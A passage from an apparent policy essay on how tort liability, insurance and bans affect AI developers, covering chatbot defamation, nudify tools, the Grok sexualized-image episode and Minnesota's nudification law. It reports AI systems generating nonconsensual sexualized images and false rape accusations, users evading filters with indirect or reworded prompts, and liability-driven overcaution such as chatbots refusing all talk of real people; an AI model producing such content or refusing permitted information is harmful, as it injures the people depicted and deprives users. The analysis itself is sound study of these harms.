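- **The victim has no physical injury.** Product liability usually covers emotional harm only when it follows from a physical one. Courts adopted that limit partly to keep the number of claimants manageable, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that only the people in the pictures could sue. The EU directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, but not humiliation by itself.

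The class action against xAI includes a product liability claim, so an American court may soon have to consider some of these objections.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would also let victims claim the company's gains, measured either as the money it saved by leaving out the safeguards or as all its profits from the unsafe product. The table shows why the first measure deters so little, but the second is much stronger. If the product made $300 million a year in profit, a 10 percent chance of losing that amount would justify a $30 million safeguard. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call taking all the profits an extreme remedy and compare the company to someone who sells dangerous drugs to children.

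Many nudify apps run on a model that another company built, so a court may have to choose which of the two companies to hold liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows the economist Steven Shavell in placing liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. It also warns that if several companies could each reduce the harm, any that faces no liability will spend too little on doing so. However, suing the model's supplier might not increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to other firms. In that model, liability gives the developer and the other firms a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also cuts the profits that pay for such spending, and either effect can be larger. In one version, the developer raises its access fees and nobody's safety spending changes.

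### When liability deters too much

The developer in the worked example could also make its chatbot refuse to discuss real people. Suppose that answers about real people earn it $40 million a year, while users, many of whom pay nothing, value them at $300 million. If every victim recovered in full, the developer would spend $30 million on the safeguard and pay $20 million to the 1,000 people it still defamed. That is $10 million more than it earns from the answers, so it would stop giving them. This would avoid $50 million in costs but deprive users of information they value at $300 million.

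A negligence rule would keep the answers available, because the developer would owe no damages once it installed the safeguard and would make a $10 million profit. But the 1,000 people would bear their own losses, and a court would tell any who sued that the developer had done nothing wrong. That could feel like a second injury to someone whom a chatbot has called a murderer, and the model does not include that injury.

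Heavy liability would also give developers more reason to block true statements, such as a report of a politician's bribery conviction, as soon as someone complains. A similar worry led the Supreme Court to adopt the actual malice rule for newspapers, but a developer has no equivalent of the reporter who will argue for keeping a story.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts find new products harder to assess than familiar ones, and that a bias against unfamiliar risks can discourage inventions that would have been safer overall. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI. It also argues that developers can always put stronger controls on models they run themselves than on open-weight models, which anyone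 can download and change. A court that asks whether a safer design was possible may therefore always find it careless to release an open-weight model.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would excuse a developer from liability if its licence forbids users to remove the safeguards. That would protect honest open-weight developers but do little for victims, since the operator of a nudify site is unlikely to obey a licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also accepts that tort law is useful where companies use AI, which is where most injuries to dignity happen.

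A small developer whose chatbot defames ten people a year causes $200,000 of harm by the example's figures. Damages would never lead it to buy a $30 million safeguard, whereas a regulation requiring the safeguard might close it down. But legal fees don't shrink with the harm as damages do, and defending one serious lawsuit could ruin a company of that size.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) admit in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that liability could make AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers unprofitable, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." They argue that a company is already liable for what its human writers publish, so excusing it when AI makes the same mistake would reward it for replacing those writers. Their argument seems right when the AI invents an accusation. Their estimate of the problem's scale is less convincing. The figure of 16,000 erroneous Google summaries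 a second assumes that every search produces a summary and that a tenth of the summaries contain errors, and most of those errors would harm nobody.

### Insurance

Insurance can remove a developer's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays the damages. Economists call this moral hazard. When 20 percent of victims recover, the safeguard saves $36 million. If the developer has full cover at a fixed premium, all of that saving goes to the insurer, and the developer has no financial reason to spend the $30 million. An insurer can counter this by cutting the premium by $36 million for developers that install the safeguard, by refusing to cover those that don't, or by making the developer pay part of every loss.

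Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance can help most with companies too poor to pay what they owe. A company with assets of $250,000, about what Lovo had when it went bankrupt, has no financial reason to spend $300,000 to prevent even $200 million of harm. If the law made it buy insurance, its premium could reflect the whole risk. But Trout expects insurers to have much less effect on small risks than on catastrophes, and he would limit compulsory insurance for leading AI developers to catastrophic losses, so it would not cover false accusations or fake nudes.

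Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, one of them removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general liability policy that normally covers libel and invasion of privacy. An insurer can therefore exclude injuries to dignity and still cover a fire caused by AI.

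It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that one of the people who drafted the AI exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By September they were on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). In November, Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*) wrote that they were spreading to professional liability policies too, and that most businesses had not checked. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for any use or development of AI from several kinds of professional and management policy.

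Insurers have reason to worry about AI-related lawsuits, which rose 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. About a tenth of the cases concerned privacy, misuse of personal data or "digital dignity".

Some insurers see AI liability as a business opportunity. Independent Agent describes a policy from a start-up called Testudo that covers defamation by AI, but only for businesses that use other companies' systems. Testudo does not yet insure developers, who it says can rely on existing technology policies.

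Losing insurance cover strengthens deterrence for a business with plenty of money. A bank that has to pay for its own chatbot's libels will choose its supplier more carefully, and may insist that the supplier repay any damages. A small firm's victim is worse off, because the firm may be unable to pay damages without insurance. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that the same set of ISO forms includes a new exclusion for punitive damages. Companies with that exclusion would have to pay punitive awards themselves, which should make those awards a stronger deterrent.

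### Whether tort liability deters in practice

Van Rooij and Brownlee collected reviews of the research on whether liability makes people more careful. In six of the seven areas they looked at, including car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products, the evidence was inconclusive. They conclude that nobody knows whether tort law deters carelessness.

Much of this research looks at what happened after a legislature reduced liability. If tort law deters careless behavior, harm should then increase. Some places replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, which pays victims regardless of who caused the crash. Six studies found that fatal accidents rose afterwards, by 2 to 15 percent, and five found no effect.

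Studies of medical malpractice are more relevant to dignity, because several examine caps on damages for pain and distress, and such damages make up most of what a deepfake victim could claim. In the most recent review that van Rooij and Brownlee cite, most studies of these caps found no clear effect on the quality of care. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that introduced such caps between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals elsewhere, and found that patient safety generally got worse after the change. In their abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces on its blog, they call the evidence consistent. Their study is good evidence that damages for distress can affect behaviour, at least in hospitals.

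Company directors are the exception in van Rooij and Brownlee's survey. When insurance protects them from shareholder lawsuits, they take more risks, such as overpaying for other companies. Managers at AI developers also compare costs, so this finding may be a better guide to their behaviour than research on drivers. In the same studies, insurers charged riskier companies more but did not monitor their behaviour, which is discouraging for the use of insurance as a form of regulation.

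The chance of paying may matter more than the amount. Research on crime suggests that punishment starts to deter only when offenders face a 25 to 40 percent chance of it, depending on the crime. In one laboratory game, students could claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not keep players cooperating, but they cooperated more when claims were likely enough to succeed or when damages were tripled. Developers have lawyers and budgets, so they presumably weigh risks better than criminals or students do, and these thresholds may not apply to them. Still, the thresholds are all far above 1 percent.

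People also respond to the risk they imagine. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite a study that found doctors in Texas feared lawsuits much more than doctors in Denmark did, and ordered more unnecessary tests to protect themselves, though they knew less about the law. One well-publicized verdict could have a similar effect on an AI company. Its managers might pay for a safeguard they would skip in the worked example. Or, like the Texan doctors, they might protect themselves in a way that leaves other people worse off, by having the chatbot refuse to say anything about real people.

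## What developers did after being sued, fined or ordered to stop

Developers have changed their products under pressure several times since 2023. In the best-documented cases, they acted within days of a public outcry or a complaint from someone powerful, long before a court could have awarded damages. Some may have acted early because they expected lawsuits, so liability could still have played a part.

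### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, xAI let X users alter posted photographs by asking Grok. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

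The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualized, which scales up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's count included images of men and children, and pictures of people in swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an early report from a European non-profit, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of the Grok images it analysed.

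The Center's figure for children, about 23,000, is much less certain because it is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and software can easily misjudge a person's age.

These counts also don't show whether the people pictured consented. A later study by Fontana and colleagues gives some idea of how often users were altering pictures of themselves. Of 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced a sexualized image on request, users presented themselves as the person shown in only 57.

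### Two restrictions in six days

The first admission of fault was a post on Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot can easily generate such a statement. xAI replied to journalists with "legacy media lies" (Kurtenbach 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). According to TechSpot, X blamed its users and warned that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it.

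Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, RTTNews reports. X announced its first restriction the day before that deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure beforehand | What X or xAI changed | What remained possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 January | Ofcom's questions, inquiries in several other countries, worldwide press coverage | Only paying users could ask Grok's account on X for images | Subscribers could still undress people, and Grok's website stayed free |
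| 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened investigations | Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes for anyone | Free users could still alter photographs elsewhere on X and in Grok's app |
| June | Questions from WIRED magazine | Some sexual deepfakes disappeared from Grok's website and X | Users went on sharing ways around the filters |
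| By October | Ofcom found gaps in X's age checks | X closed the gaps immediately | Ofcom continued to investigate illegal images |

xAI said that charging for image requests would let it hold abusers accountable. It also promised to block such edits in places where they were illegal, which left users elsewhere with more freedom.

### What testers found afterwards

The Associated Press checked the second restriction the morning after X announced it. Kurtenbach reports that free users could still alter pictures with X's "Edit image" button, and that someone with a free account in California could still edit pictures to show people in bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

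For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok prompts about people and told it that those people had not consented. According to the security firm Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could easily be chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same prompts, so xAI could evidently have blocked them with methods its competitors already had.

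Fontana and colleagues found a rate of about 3 percent after both restrictions. This isn't comparable to the January figures of 41 and 65 percent, because those counted every sexualized picture, while this study counted only those that a user had explicitly requested and that seemed to show a real person. The study had no data from before the restrictions, so it can't show whether the rate rose or fell. The problem persisted, with the daily share above 4 percent on several days and once above 6 percent.

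The study found 839 people who had obtained such images. The 170 who made repeat requests accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine accounts for a fifth. By then only subscribers were supposed to be able to ask Grok's account for images, so X presumably had payment details for those nine, and suspending them would have cost it almost nothing.

In June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some were of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and that users got around the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly. It also reports preliminary findings by Canada's privacy commissioner that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

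The restrictions therefore seem to have ended the mass production of these images in public without removing Grok's ability to make them.

### Which pressure came before which change

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January, the day after the second restriction, and the class action followed on the 23rd. Neither suit can have caused the restrictions X had already imposed. X's lawyers could foresee such claims, but they would also have expected years of litigation before anyone collected money.

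A company loses users on the first day of a national block. That loss is certain, whereas the chance of having to pay damages is small. Governments can also lift a block quickly if the company makes changes, and some did so after xAI added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Indonesia and Malaysia are probably not X's most profitable markets, but other governments were threatening to follow them.

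xAI also had a commercial reason to delay. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

xAI first restricted Grok's public account, whose pictures any journalist or regulator could see, and left the app and website much freer. This suggests that the company was trying mainly to end a scandal rather than to protect the people in the pictures, although public images also reach more viewers and so do more harm, which is another possible reason to restrict them first.

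Once the lawsuits began, xAI mostly defended itself. It contested the plaintiffs' anonymity and their choice of court, and in July it began suing users who it said had evaded its filters. Suing users might deter some people, but it also supports xAI's argument that they are to blame. In May, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok, InternetUA reports. The reserve is large and shows that the company expected to pay some claimants, but it came four months after the main restrictions, and no comparable new safeguard appears to have accompanied it.

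Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that xAI had deliberately used weak safeguards to attract users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the company as responding that it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections earlier in the year. In that statement, the company did not say which complaint, regulator or court had prompted the changes.

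Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that unverified accounts could sometimes open pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case for the time being. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, but it is the best example here of a company repairing a specific defect that a regulator found. Ofcom's power to fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block it presumably helped. Ofcom had made no finding on the Grok images by October, nine months after it opened the case.

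### Google's quick withdrawal and its slow corrections

In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, an open-weight model for software developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had generated a false story about a state trooper and her 1987 campaign for the state senate, and included links that didn't support it. There was no such accusation, and her campaign was in 1998.

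Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could type questions to it. Google said it had never intended the public to use Gemma for factual questions. The model itself did not change, so it could still repeat the false accusation. Developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

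Robby Starbuck had complained to Google in December 2023 and was still finding new accusations in October 2025. Blackburn didn't sue, but she sat on the Senate committee that oversees technology companies and had questioned a Google executive about Starbuck's case at a hearing shortly before she wrote. Her position probably explains part of why Google responded to her faster. Google may also have moved faster because it gave up very little by taking a developers' model off one website, whereas Starbuck's complaints concerned products that it wanted everyone to use.

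The Munich order against AI Overviews has had less visible effect. The false overviews about the two publishers had disappeared before the court ruled, perhaps because of the complaint or perhaps because the system happened to generate different text. Google does not appear to have announced any wider change to the feature since.

Google responded faster to newspaper coverage in January 2026, on a subject unrelated to anyone's reputation. After The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave misleading information about liver blood tests, Google stopped showing the overviews for some of those searches. The paper found that slightly reworded searches still produced them. Small changes in wording also got around OpenAI's name filter.

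### Bans on the tool itself

Minnesota tried to remove nudification tools from the market with a law that Governor Tim Walz signed in May 2026. It forbids website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original. The Senate passed it unanimously and only one member of the House withheld support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can also sue for damages.

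AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that follows the case, says the penalty applies to each violation. If so, a developer whose filter failed 100 times could owe $50 million. A better filter should cost less than an expected penalty on that scale. But since no filter is perfect, the penalty also gives a developer reason to refuse all edits to pictures of people, leave the state, or challenge the law in court.

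xAI went to court on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts far more speech than the First Amendment permits. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on the 31st, because the company had waited almost three months after the law was signed. The ban took effect the next day. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state.

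The ban had been in force for two months when the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put it on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so little can be inferred from it about whether the law will survive. The court appears not to have decided the appeal by early December.

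In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person in it expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, journalism and research. The court concluded that these limits kept the law from suppressing more speech than necessary.

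The comparison suggests that Minnesota could repair its ban by adding an exception for consent, but such an exception is harder to apply to a tool than to a person. Someone who posts a former girlfriend's picture usually knows whether she agreed, whereas an app cannot determine this from a photograph. The exception would either require the app to verify the woman's identity or let it rely on the user's word.

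xAI told the appeals court that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people. If that is true, the ban should cost it little, except that even rare failures are expensive at $500,000 each.

British ministers announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, just before the Grok scandal, and in January they proposed making it a crime to supply tools designed for that purpose. A ban limited to tools designed for nudification is easier to defend than Minnesota's but would probably miss a general-purpose system such as Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI images that users share on a social network, but the law firm Katten explains that it does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography.

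The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to add a ban on nudification systems to the EU's AI Act. Its version exempted systems with effective safeguards. This is closer to a negligence rule than Minnesota's law is, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would not owe a penalty for every image that got through.

### Closing nudify sites

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

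Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated in 2025 that 85 such sites together earned up to $36 million a year. That averages at most about $420,000 a site, so Briver's payment would equal at least about three months of an average site's income. The injunction probably mattered more than the money. But an operator who never appears in court can ignore both, and ClothOff was still in business in October 2025, when a teenager sued it.

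Several operators have responded by withdrawing from individual countries. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for lacking age checks, and the company blocked British visitors. The same month, a company behind some of the most popular nudify services in Australia withdrew from the country after a warning from the eSafety Commissioner. A block helps an Australian schoolgirl if the boy who wants to make a fake nude image of her gives up when the site doesn't load. It doesn't stop users abroad or a boy who hides his location with a widely available VPN.

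MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 because, according to its notice, a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. Losing a supplier can shut a site immediately, wherever its owners are. The site does not appear to have returned, but similar communities already existed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted 12,151 contributors to the deepfake section of one forum they studied, compared with the 1,880 that earlier researchers had found on MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes itself had grown after Reddit closed a deepfake community on its platform.

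Closing a large site may still help people whose pictures were on it, and makes the material harder for newcomers to find. But to reduce the total, governments would probably have to press the hosting, payment and sign-in companies that many such sites share. Indicator found that most of the 85 sites depended on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. These suppliers have assets and addresses, and would lose little by dropping such customers.

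### Why the timing can mislead

Some of the fall in Grok's output in January would have happened without any restriction, because requests had risen about fourteenfold after Musk's post and a craze like that soon fades. X acted within days of the peak, so nobody can separate the effect of the paywall from users' loss of interest.

The causes are just as hard to separate. In the same two weeks, xAI faced pressure from regulators in at least six countries, blocks in two countries, and newspapers around the world. SpaceX bought the company in February and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave both companies another reason to want the scandal over.

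The visible cases may also make publicity look more effective than it is. Newspapers report the results of their own campaigns, but outsiders may never learn that a developer added a filter after a lawyer's letter. OpenAI put a block in place after Brian Hood threatened to sue, and it attracted wide attention only about a year and a half later. There could be many more agreements like his, and each would be evidence that the threat of damages works.

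Minnesota's ban accidentally made a much better test possible, because it took effect on 1 August and stopped on 2 October, while neighbouring Wisconsin's law did not change on those dates. Researchers could have sent the same requests from both states in July, August and October, using photographs of volunteers, to see whether the tools refused more often in Minnesota while the penalty applied. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers will have another opportunity if the Eighth Circuit lets the ban take effect again.
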